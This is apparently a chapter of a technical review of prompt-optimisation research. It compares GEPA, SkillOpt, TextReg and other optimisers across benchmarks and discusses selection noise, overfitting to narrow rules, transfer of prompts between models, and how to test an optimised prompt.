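HotpotQA was an easier task here than in the original GEPA experiments. The model received ten paragraphs with each question, including the two it needed, so it did not need to search.

| Test score | Baseline | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
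| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

HotpotQA is scored by F1 and maths by exact match. GEPA's two gains on maths and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA are statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. SkillOpt's gain of 3.6 points with Qwen is not. GEPA found nothing better than the seed for Qwen on HotpotQA, so it returned the seed unchanged, which is a good outcome for the user.

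SkillOpt's loss with DeepSeek came from one accepted edit out of 20 proposals. The edit told the model to include qualifiers in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This helped slightly on the selection set, where a few reference answers included such qualifiers, but hurt performance much more on the test set.

The loss with Qwen is harder to explain. One accepted edit raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, too large a gain for ordinary selection noise, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. The starting score is also odd, since the baseline scored 82.2 on test questions from the same shuffled pool. The selection runs probably differed from the test runs in some way, and the edit may have fixed a problem that occurred only in the selection runs. If so, a larger selection set wouldn't have helped, but testing on separate questions still revealed the failure.

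Each result comes from one optimisation run, so the significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions but not in the search. Giummarra and colleagues ran the whole Qwen experiment twice, which gives some idea of how much the search matters. In the first attempt, SkillOpt beat GEPA on maths by 86.4 to 85.2 and lost only 0.3 points on HotpotQA. Many calls failed in that attempt, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even so, three of the four optimised texts were different the second time.

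GEPA's gains on maths were real, but they may have had little to do with better mathematical reasoning. With DeepSeek, 18 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the baseline had reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens without giving a readable answer, while GEPA's prompt told the model to reply with only the final answer. In the other six, the baseline's answer was correct but in the wrong form, such as 106 where the scoring code expected 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty reasoning. They didn't do the same check for Qwen, whose new prompt contains similar rules about format and length.

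### GEPA against a much simpler search

Even when a gain is real, the optimiser's special features may not have produced it. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this by removing those features. In its search, a model writes prompts from a few randomly chosen examples, and the software scores each one on selection tasks and keeps the best. The model never reads failures or revises an earlier prompt. This is essentially APE, the 2022 method, with a newer model writing the prompts.

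On the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper, these were the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| | No optimisation | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Format constraints | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Finding evidence | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Privacy | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Competition maths | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Mixed maths | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

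The simple search used 55% fewer rollouts than GEPA on average and cost $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. Its prompts were also shorter, at 591 tokens compared with 2,105 on HotpotQA.

The tie on average slightly overstates the simple search's performance, because it leaves out a first run at finding evidence that scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts. Chen judged that budget too small and reported a second run with about as many rollouts as GEPA. Using the first score would lower the average to 59.6. Each result comes from a single run, so neither a tie nor a gap of 1.5 points means much.

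GEPA's lead on HotpotQA looks more solid. Even with six times the rollouts, the simple search rose from 59.0 to 63.7 and didn't catch up. Reading the failures probably helps there because the program has several steps and the final score doesn't show which step failed. On most of the other benchmarks, asking a good model for a prompt and checking the result worked as well as the more elaborate method.

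Chen's experiments also contain some of the widest gaps between selection and test scores. A prompt for format constraints scored 96.7 on 30 selection tasks but 51.5 on the test set. Part of that gap must come from the new kinds of constraint in the test set rather than luck. On competition maths, a prompt scored 80.0 on 15 selection problems and 48.0 on the test set. On the mixed maths benchmark, trying more candidates raised the selection score but lowered the test score, as one would expect if the extra candidates mainly created more chances for a prompt to score well by luck.

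### Two studies that found little or no gain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested six optimisation methods on four tasks, including news summaries and requests from real users. They ran each combination three times with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line. Of the 72 optimised prompts, 49% scored below the unoptimised one. Optimisation did worse on Amazon's Nova Lite, where 14 of the 24 combinations of method and task scored below the unoptimised prompt, 7 scored above it and 3 scored the same.

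The coin flip in the title is an average of two different situations. On one of the four tasks, all six methods improved on the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task succeeded, about two thirds of the runs on the other three failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to format, arguing that optimisation helped when the task rewarded a form of answer that the model could produce but didn't by default.

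The optimisers in this study had 20 training questions and the tests had 100, so a real gain of one or two points would have been too small to detect, and many of the "failures" may be ties. The six methods included APE and OPRO but not GEPA or SkillOpt. The study is good evidence against trusting an older optimiser's results on an open-ended task, but weaker evidence about methods that read detailed feedback.

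In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested newer methods, including GEPA, on a strong reasoning model, Qwen3.8 Flash. GEPA changed the score on a financial analysis task by 0.2 points. The other optimisers also brought no significant gain, on that task or on several public benchmarks. The exception was GPT-6, on which GEPA raised the financial analysis score from 70.4 to 84.4. Roughly a quarter of that gain came from rules that copied the scoring code's criteria.

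These results are only suggestive. The main tests used 20 held-out examples. If the metric were pass or fail and two prompts disagreed on a tenth of the tasks, the typical error in the difference between their scores would be 7 points. Yang and Li treat differences of less than one point as noise because they scored the same prompt repeatedly. But repeated scoring measures only how much the model's answers vary, not how much the result depends on which 20 examples they drew. The paper also gets the title of one optimiser wrong and credits GEPA and ProTeGi to the wrong people, so its details may not have been checked carefully.

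### Headroom

Both studies explain their results by headroom, the most a system's score could rise by changing only its prompt:

$$H = s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{base}}$$

Here $s_{\text{base}}$ is the current score and $s_{\text{max}}$ is the score with the best possible prompt. No optimiser can produce a real gain larger than the headroom, $H$. Nobody can try every prompt, so $s_{\text{max}}$ is unknown, and finding a better prompt shows only that the headroom was at least as large as the gain. It is easier to recognise when there is almost no headroom. In Gong and Wen (2026), *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, the maths benchmarks started at 97% accuracy on average, which left at most three points to gain.

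A low score doesn't guarantee headroom, since the cause may be something a prompt can't change. Yang and Li divide the possible causes into three:

| Cause of failure | Their test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 190 graduate-level science questions | GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none |
| The output limit is too short | Answers capped at 150 tokens | Every method stayed at the lowest possible score |
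| Format or procedure is wrong | Financial analysis with GPT-6 | GEPA gained about 14 points |

Optimising the prompt makes sense when the model can do the task but does it in the wrong way or gives the answer in the wrong form. If the model lacks the information to answer, the remedy is to use a better model or let it look things up. If it reaches a length limit, the remedy is to raise the limit.

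The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, DeepSeek hit the length limit on 12 maths problems, and GEPA fixed that with an instruction to leave out the explanation. A prompt can help with a length limit if the model is writing more than it needs to, but not if the limit is 150 tokens and the task needs more. A prompt can also sometimes supply missing knowledge. When Agrawal and colleagues added passages from chip manuals to GEPA's feedback, the optimised prompt gave the target model some of that knowledge. This worked because many programs for one chip depend on the same facts. Graduate-level science questions each depend on different facts, too many to fit in one prompt.

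Reading 20 or 30 failures will often show a designer whether they share a cause that a few sentences in the prompt could fix. The prompt has room to improve if half the failures are correct answers in the wrong format, but probably not much if each answer is wrong for its own reason.

### Why the large published gains can still be real

Selection noise can't explain the large gains in the original GEPA paper, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets. Chen also found large gains on the same benchmarks, including 29 points on HotpotQA. The studies that found small or no gains differ from these in several ways that affect how much room there was for improvement.

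The size of a reported gain depends partly on the seed, the prompt the optimiser starts from. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer optimiser of that name, deliberately started every method from a bad prompt, the lowest-scoring one in a small pool. For the privacy benchmark, that prompt told the model to refuse to answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 31% to 71% with GEPA and 75% with ESPO. On school maths problems, both optimisers raised the score from 33% to 97%. A model of that class can solve such problems with almost any reasonable prompt, so most of this gain comes from undoing the harm done by the seed. The setup is fair for comparing optimisers, but the results are a poor guide to what a team with a decent prompt should expect.

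Hu and Tang tested how the starting instruction affects the gain. When the small Qwen model began with a one-sentence instruction, its score at sorting questions rose by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it in the first round of rewriting. They then restarted the loop from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the average reported gain across four runs was 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA ran for ten hours on a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt and returned it unchanged.

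The gain also depends on the model. Qwen3 8B, from 2025, scored 42 on HotpotQA before optimisation in the original experiments, and newer models may already do much of what its optimised prompt had to spell out. But the newer models in the study by Giummarra and colleagues also had an easier version of the task, so their higher baseline doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. GPT-6's gain in financial analysis, if it holds up, suggests that a better prompt can still help even a very capable model when the scoring follows particular conventions.

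Feedback is probably the other large factor. On the original HotpotQA task, the list of missed documents showed GEPA what to fix in the search prompt. When the model already has the right paragraphs, a failure mostly shows that its answer was worded differently from the reference answer. A rule drawn from one such failure can easily be wrong for the next, as SkillOpt's edit about qualifiers was.

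*MAS-PromptBench* found a similar split. GEPA improved a single agent on all five tasks, but when several agents worked together, the results ranged from large gains to severe losses. Overall, the evidence favours optimisation when the starting prompt is crude, the program has several steps and the feedback identifies what went wrong. When a strong model already has a competent prompt for a simple task, optimisation will most likely make no difference.

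### A test procedure

A team can find out which situation it is in without much statistics. These steps follow from the studies above:

1. Before the first run, set aside a test set that neither the optimiser nor anyone revising the metric will use.
2. Score the seed twice on the same selection tasks. The difference shows how much the model's answers vary by themselves.
3. Run the optimiser at least three times with different random seeds, and also try a simple search of the kind Chen used.
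4. Pick the final prompt by selection score, not by test score.
5. Run the seed and the final prompt on the same test tasks in the same period, alternating between them.
6. Count the tasks that only the new prompt got right and those that only the seed got right.

Step 5 guards against changes in the model itself. Yang and Li scored the same prompt at 87.3% on the graduate-level science questions and at 65.0% two days later. They traced the drop to the company serving the model. If they had scored the seed on the first day and an optimised prompt on the second, they would have blamed the optimiser for a loss of 22 points. During outages, an access service also sent some of their requests to a different model without telling them, so the model name returned with each answer is worth recording.

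Comparing the two prompts task by task makes the test much more sensitive, because tasks that both get right or both get wrong drop out. For a pass-or-fail metric, if the prompts disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the typical error in the measured gain is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

In DeepSeek's maths test, only one of the two prompts led to the correct answer on 22 of the 250 problems, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. GEPA's gain of 5.6 points is about three times that. GEPA's prompt was the correct one on 18 of those 22 problems, and 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 4 times in 1,000. To confirm a gain of 2 points when the prompts differ at the same rate, a team would need roughly 900 test tasks. Many teams have fewer, and they should report that they can't tell whether a gain that small is real.

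Several runs are necessary because one run shows only what one search happened to find. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of one winning prompt from the performance a team can expect if it runs the optimiser and deploys the result. Its reporting method, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of candidate prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. In each split, one part is used to weight the candidates and the other to score them, so no task is used for both. By default, though, a candidate that leads its rival by 10 points gets only about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, whereas a team will normally deploy only the best prompt. SIREN also doesn't rerun the search, so it can't replace step 3.

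The team can use a test set for only one decision. If the team reads the failures, changes the metric and reruns the optimiser, the old test tasks have influenced the new prompt, so the team needs fresh ones.

ESPO partly addresses the problem of choosing among candidates with similar scores. It draws 30 tasks at random from its 30 selection tasks, allowing repeats, and records which candidate scores best on that sample. It does this 20 times and returns the candidate with the most wins, or the shorter prompt if there is a tie. A prompt that leads only because of one or two unusual tasks will lose whenever the sample leaves them out.

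The evidence for resampling is thin. When the task was judging the mood of tweets, adding it to GEPA raised the test score from 68.6% to 72.2%. But adding it to versions of ESPO that had only one of the two other components raised the score by just 0.2 points each time. The full ESPO scored 74.8% with 20 resamples and 73.8% with one, a difference well within the margin of error for 500 tweets. Resampling also adds no new information. If all 30 tasks happen to be a kind that one prompt handles well, that prompt will also score best in most of the resamples, and only tasks from outside the selection set can reveal its weaknesses.

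## Using an optimised prompt on new inputs, tasks and models

A test set shows whether a gain is more than selection noise, but only on tasks like those the optimiser used. Suppose the hypothetical refund assistant passes a test that covers new requests of the same kind. The company then starts selling subscriptions, so customers ask for refunds on half-used months, and later it replaces the model. The prompt can still fail on a shifted or harder task, or with another model, so each change needs its own evidence.

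### Broad and narrow rules

*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two example rules for a task in which a model counts the items in a text. The broad rule is to list each item before giving the count, and the narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits.

If 5% of the training texts mention tomatoes, about 5% of the test texts will too, so both rules can raise the test score. If the task then shifts to longer lists, or to musical instruments, only the broad rule still helps. The tomato rule takes up space and may distract the model. Optimisers that read failures tend to write such narrow rules, because every failure involves specific details.

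Fu and colleagues call the resulting problem prompt distributional overfitting. They define it through the gap between a prompt's error on a new distribution of tasks, $\mathcal{D}'$, and its error on the training tasks:

$$\Delta(p;\mathcal{D}') = L_{\mathcal{D}'}(p) - L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

A prompt overfits in this sense if optimisation lowers the training error but widens the gap between it and the error on new tasks. Such a prompt can still be worth using. If the training error falls from 20% to 10% and the error on new tasks falls from 40% to 35%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25, but the prompt has improved on both. It is more worrying if the optimised prompt does worse on new tasks than the seed prompt did.

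Gao and colleagues found a real counterpart to the tomato rule. They ran GEPA on the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, and the resulting prompt included advice on line segments of fixed length that join two axes, which seems to come from one training problem. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 46.9% on the 2025 problems with that prompt and 47.0% without it.

Their own optimiser, trained on two of the 2024 problems, produced a prompt instructing the model to write out all its thinking, including doubts and dead ends. This raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 problems and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 ones. It also helped on two rounds of another competition. The results depended heavily on the choice of training problems, though. A different pair gave 50.1% on the 2025 problems, and two runs on a single problem gave 47.8% and 45.0%. On format constraints, training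 on fewer tasks made the results worse. A small training set can therefore produce either broad advice or a prompt that suits only those few tasks.

### Putting a number on narrowness

Fu and colleagues propose a measure that combines a prompt's length with the narrowness of its rules:

$$\text{inefficiency} = \text{length in tokens} \times (1 - \text{average scope})$$

A rule's scope runs from 0 to 1. It is the rule's average relevance over all the inputs that the prompt should handle. Take a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 and a 1,200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4:

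$$400 \times (1 - 0.9) = 40, \qquad 1{,}200 \times (1 - 0.4) = 720$$

The longer prompt has three times as many tokens but 18 times the inefficiency.

Those scopes are invented. A team could only estimate real ones, because an exact figure would require judging every rule against every possible input. TextReg, the optimiser that Fu and colleagues built on this idea, has a language model judge whether the latest edit made the rules broader or narrower, and never calculates scope.

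The measure is a limited guide to quality. A 10,000-token prompt whose rules all applied to every input would have an inefficiency of zero, however much it cost to run. A narrow rule also isn't necessarily wasteful, since a rule about products that have injured someone might apply to one refund request in 500 and still be the most important sentence in the prompt.

### How TextReg works

TextReg extends TextGrad, which revises a prompt from written criticism. Each round has four steps:

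1. Run the current prompt on three training tasks and have a model criticise it.
2. Have a model sort the criticisms into general rules, patches for a single case and matters of style. Keep only the general rules, without names and numbers. A running list records how often each rule has come up, and recurring rules are more likely to pass.
3. Rewrite the prompt and compare it with the previous version. The software checks whether it has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether the rules have become narrower.
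4. If either has happened, have a model write advice on what to merge, shorten or generalise, and use that advice in the next rewrite. If the advice conflicts with a correction the task needs, the correction takes priority.

Step 2 is meant to drop comments on format only when format doesn't affect correctness. Many of the real gains in earlier studies came from format rules, so a useful rule could be lost if the sorting model misclassifies a comment.

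### Results on harder and related tasks

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on the same puzzles with five and seven. In one kind of puzzle, the model works out the order of some objects from clues. In the other, it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. They also optimised on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, and tested on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. REVOLVE, one of the comparison methods, is a relative of TextGrad that also considers how the model's answers change between rounds. These are average scores over four small models, with four optimisation runs for each method:

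| Test task | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Tracking five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Tracking seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

TextGrad did worse than the seed prompt on four of the six tasks. But on new puzzles of the original size, with three objects to track, TextGrad scored 89.8, TextReg 86.0 and the seed prompt 84.5, so an ordinary test set would have ranked TextGrad's prompt first.

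TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on ordering five objects with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. TextReg scored 57.9 and TextGrad 46.1, but the plain prompt scored 57.0, so nearly all of the gap came from TextGrad lowering the score. The tracking puzzles are better evidence that TextReg can improve a prompt for harder tasks, since it beat the plain prompt by about 12 points on them. On the other four tasks, it was within about two points of the plain prompt.

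Length explains only part of the difference. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while their average score on seven-object puzzles with two of the models fell from 42.0 to 39.8. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and scored 47.0, but REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, and scored only 43.9. Adding a length penalty to TextGrad also helped less than TextReg did.

TextReg makes about twice as many model calls as TextGrad during optimisation. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad make a similar number, by having it write eight versions of each revision and choose the best, TextReg's average lead on the four puzzle tasks shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3.

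The table also mixes two changes. Fu and colleagues optimised the prompts with Qwen2.5 7B and tested them on four other models, so the task and the model changed together. For tracking seven objects, they also tried optimising and testing on the same model:

| TextReg's lead over TextGrad | Prompt made with Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt made with the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3 | 3.2 |
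| Phi-3.5 Mini | −0.6 | 1.7 |

With Llama, most of TextReg's lead disappeared when only the task changed. This test covered one task and two models, but it suggests that the main table overstates how much TextReg helps when the task gets harder and nothing else changes. The results are decent evidence that narrow rules can hurt performance on shifted tasks, but weaker evidence that TextReg is the best remedy.

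### Which edits help on which tasks

If some kinds of edit reliably helped on one type of task and hurt on another, a team could predict which prompts would carry over. Gong and Wen looked for such patterns in about 20,000 prompt revisions made by MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, with five models and 11 benchmarks. They recorded how much each revision changed accuracy and had GPT-4o rate the prompts on 12 qualities, including clarity, redundant text and instructions to the model to monitor its reasoning. Within each of five groups of tasks, they compared revisions that increased a quality with those that didn't, adjusting for differences such as the model and the length of the earlier prompt.

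Twelve qualities and five groups make 60 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if none of the qualities mattered. Eleven did, and two survived a standard correction for the number of tests:

| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Sequential reasoning | −0.060 |
| More self-monitoring instructions | Sequential reasoning | +0.062 |

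Each difference is about six percentage points. Of the roughly 20,000 revisions, the 60 tests used only 2,095, all from MIPROv2. The other 17,708 served as a rough check on the direction of some patterns. The sequential results come from only one dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of several words.

One of the checks gave the opposite result. Gong and Wen use word count as a simple proxy for redundant text, but on this dataset, revisions that added words did better by 9.7 points. The extra words may have been useful, or GPT-4o's ratings of redundancy may measure something else.

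A separate analysis of inserted phrases found two more associations that remained significant after correction. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with maths scores 10.3 points lower, mostly because of one dataset, and requests to be brief with logic scores 8.3 points lower.

The abstract makes much broader claims. It says that edits adding complexity or reminders hurt performance on both maths and questions that need several facts, that edits adding steps help with logic, and that these effects are robust and hold across optimisers. Most of these patterns didn't survive the correction, including every result for questions that need several facts. The associations that did survive may not be causal. An optimiser may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already performing badly, which would make them look harmful even if they did nothing. The findings are useful as ideas to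 test, but they aren't a good enough reason to ban a type of edit.

### Moving a prompt to another model

The most encouraging result on changing models comes from GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written using Qwen3 8B and gave them, unchanged, to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from a different company:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, seed prompts | Prompts made with Qwen3 8B | Prompts made with GPT-4.1 Mini |
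|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 |
| Format constraints | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 |
| Finding evidence | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 |
| Privacy | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 |
| Competition maths | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 |
| Mixed maths | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 |

The borrowed prompts kept about three quarters of the gain from optimising directly. They also did better on average than the prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad produced using GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

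About half of the total gain comes from the Wikipedia questions. The prompts for these describe the purpose of each step in the program. For example, the second search should look for documents the first one missed, whichever model does the searching. The transferred prompts kept much less of the gain on the two maths benchmarks, and the rise on competition maths was five more correct answers out of 150. Maths prompts may depend more on how a particular model behaves. These results come from single runs that moved prompts from a weaker model to a stronger one, and moving them the other way could give different results.

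*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. It introduces an optimiser that uses visual feedback. TextGrad's prompt for Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.3 on that model. Prompts that the new optimiser had written for three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher there, and its prompt for Qwen3.5-4B scored highest, at 75.0. In both studies, prompts that a better optimiser wrote for other models beat a prompt that a weaker optimiser wrote for the model being tested.

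Other results are less favourable. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transfer mostly made no difference or hurt on a task where a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. The average change in accuracy was −1.4%, and the model gave the same answer with the borrowed prompt as with its usual one about 90% of the time. *APO-DD* (2026) moved prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. One set of optimised prompts mostly still beat the seed, but another, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse than the seed with Gemma in most settings.

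*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reports that earlier researchers named this problem "model drifting", and cites work showing that the best prompt templates may not carry over even between models in the same family. But the maths prompt that Gao and colleagues made for a small Qwen3 model also helped a larger one.

A likely reason for the mixed results is that many optimised rules correct mistakes specific to one model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same one-line instruction to find the best move in chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an illegal move 0.2% of the time and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor 9.0% of the time, even though both received a list of the legal moves. Some of these errors may be bad formatting, so a firm rule about format could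 help Muse Spark a lot but would fix almost nothing in Gemini.

Shortening a prompt for one model can also make it less likely to work on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) took six models, shortened worked examples for each one as far as possible without causing it to fail, then tested each shortened version on the other five. One version made for Qwen2.5 32B failed on all five. One model may need text that another doesn't, so the compact prompts that TextReg favours won't necessarily transfer.

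A team that changes models can reasonably start from the old optimised prompt, but it should test the seed prompt on the new model too. If the seed prompt performs just as well, the old rules are probably correcting mistakes that the new model doesn't make.

### Choosing between models

The same dependence on the model makes it harder to choose a model. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking stays the same when each model has its own optimised prompt. They used TextGrad to optimise instructions for five models from 2024 on eight datasets, five of them from the software company SAP.

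They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Five models make ten pairs, so if seven pairs keep their order and three switch, tau is 0.4. The average over the eight datasets was 0.23, so only about six pairs in ten kept their order, compared with the five expected by chance.

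Optimising the prompt raised one model's score on extracting data from delivery notes from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the example Sadjoli and colleagues give, the model had been returning empty values, and the optimised prompt fixed that. Another model rose from 66.4% to 96.8% on multiple-choice science questions, which put it level with the best. A company choosing between the models on default prompts would have rejected both for faults that a better prompt could fix.

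The average tau probably makes the effect look bigger than it is, though. After optimisation, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% on the science questions, so their order means little. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the optimisation runs, and some test sets were small. The top model fell to last place on questions to a business consultancy assistant, but that test had only 74 questions. For the task of turning requests into database queries, they tested on all 56 examples, including those used for optimisation, so the scores may not hold on new requests.

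Still, the large individual changes support the paper's main advice to optimise for each model before choosing one. The same reasoning applies when a company considers replacing a model. If it tests the new model with a prompt written for the old one, the old model has an unfair advantage. The comparison is fairer if both models get the same optimiser, training tasks and budget, and are scored on tasks that neither optimisation run has used. The company can also report each model's score with the seed prompt, to show how much the model depends on optimisation.

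### What theory can guarantee

Statistical theory offers some assurance about new inputs of the same kind. A generalisation bound is a formula that limits how much worse a prompt can do on new tasks than on the tasks used to measure it. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applied a family of such results, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, to prompts. For a single prompt $p$, a standard version is

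$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(p)$ is the error rate of prompt $p$ on $m$ sample tasks, and $R(p)$ is its error rate over the whole distribution those tasks came from. $P(p)$ is the probability that a language model, called the prior, would write exactly that prompt. The guarantee fails with probability at most $\delta$.

The bound holds for all possible prompts at once, so it remains valid however long the optimiser searched and however lucky its choice was. To achieve this, it includes a penalty for unlikely text, which is larger for long or odd prompts than for short, natural ones.

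With few examples, the penalty can be so large that the bound exceeds 100% error and is useless. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, reduced it by first telling the prior what the task was about. The prior then finds a relevant prompt less surprising. They used the 2023 optimiser by Pryzant and colleagues to write prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In some runs, the optimiser minimised a bound of this type instead of the training error:

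| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Optimised for the bound | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The prompt optimised for the bound was "Is this hate speech?", and the one optimised for accuracy was a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. The longer prompt did better in training and worse on the test, as one would expect from overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. A guarantee that the error is below 46.8% also has little practical use when the measured error is 11.2%. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as progress, since many bounds for large models exceed 100%.

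For the page-long prompts that GEPA writes, this kind of bound has almost nothing to offer. Suppose the prior gives each token of a 1,000-token prompt an average probability of about one in seven. Then $-\ln P(p)$ is about 2,000. With 300 sample tasks and $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}000 + 8}{600}} \approx 1.83$$

or 183 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 100,000 tasks. Long prompts can still work well on new inputs, but a team has to show that with a separate test set.

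The bounds also assume that the sample tasks are drawn independently from the distribution the prompt will face, and that the errors don't vary too wildly, which is always true of scores between 0 and 1. The team can't use the same tasks both to choose the prior and to measure the prompt's error.

The first assumption fails when the task shifts. Suppose the hate-speech prompt has a true error rate of 11.2%, and then 20% of the messages start coming from a new forum with its own slang. The error on the other 80% stays the same, but the bound places no limit on the error for the new messages. In the worst case, the prompt gets all of them wrong:

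$$0.8 \times 11.2\% + 0.2 \times 100\% \approx 29\%$$

If all the inputs are new, as when Fu and colleagues moved from three objects to seven, the worst case is 100%. The formula also gives the same result for the tomato rule and the listing rule if they are equally likely under the prior, because it depends on how improbable the words are and not on how often a rule applies.

The guarantee also fails when the model changes, because the measured error $\hat{R}(p)$ came from the old model's answers and the new model will give different ones. The team has to measure the error again with the new model, on tasks from the distribution where the prompt will now be used.

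## Human-written and machine-written instructions compared

Most of the gains described so far are measured against a seed prompt, which is often a single line. A team deciding who should write its instructions needs to compare the optimiser's prompt with one that a person has worked on. Few researchers have made that comparison, and when they do, the human-written prompts are sometimes weak. In *GFlowPO* (2026), for example, the "manual" prompts are short task descriptions, while the optimised ones spell out implicit rules that a person could also have written down.

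### A hand-written prompt on two benchmarks

Giummarra and colleagues included a hand-written prompt in their tests of GEPA and SkillOpt. For each benchmark they wrote about 50 words, following standard prompt-writing practice:

| Test score | One-line seed | Hand-written | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
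| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |

The hand-written prompt scored higher than SkillOpt's file in all four cases, by up to four points. GEPA's prompt scored higher still, but on HotpotQA no prompt scored higher than the single line. The extra rules in the hand-written prompt for HotpotQA were sensible, such as using only the paragraphs provided and combining facts from several of them. But they lowered the score by more than two points with each model, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

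On maths, GEPA's prompts beat the human-written one by 3.6 points with both models. The human-written prompt asked the model to reason step by step, "showing the key passages", and to end with the answer in a box. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek told it to reason internally and output only the box. Many of the failures with the seed prompt happened because the model ran out of space before answering, so asking for visible working was probably a mistake. GEPA also learned from feedback how the answer key writes multiple-choice letters, which a person could learn only by reading the key or the failures. The paper doesn't report how long the writer spent, but it says the prompt was used "as-is", so the writer apparently didn't revise it after seeing results.

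With Qwen, GEPA's longer prompt used 63% more tokens per maths problem than the seed prompt, counting input and output, and the hand-written prompt used the fewest.

In the pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA returned a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt ran for more than 11 hours and rejected all 20 of its own edits. Although neither improved the prompt, the main study suggests it was not close to the best possible, because there the one-line prompt beat a hand-written one. If the pilot's prompt was similar to that hand-written one, deleting most of it would have raised the score, but neither optimiser found that improvement. Optimisers that revise prompts in response to failures tend to add rules, so they may be poor at detecting when a prompt has too many.

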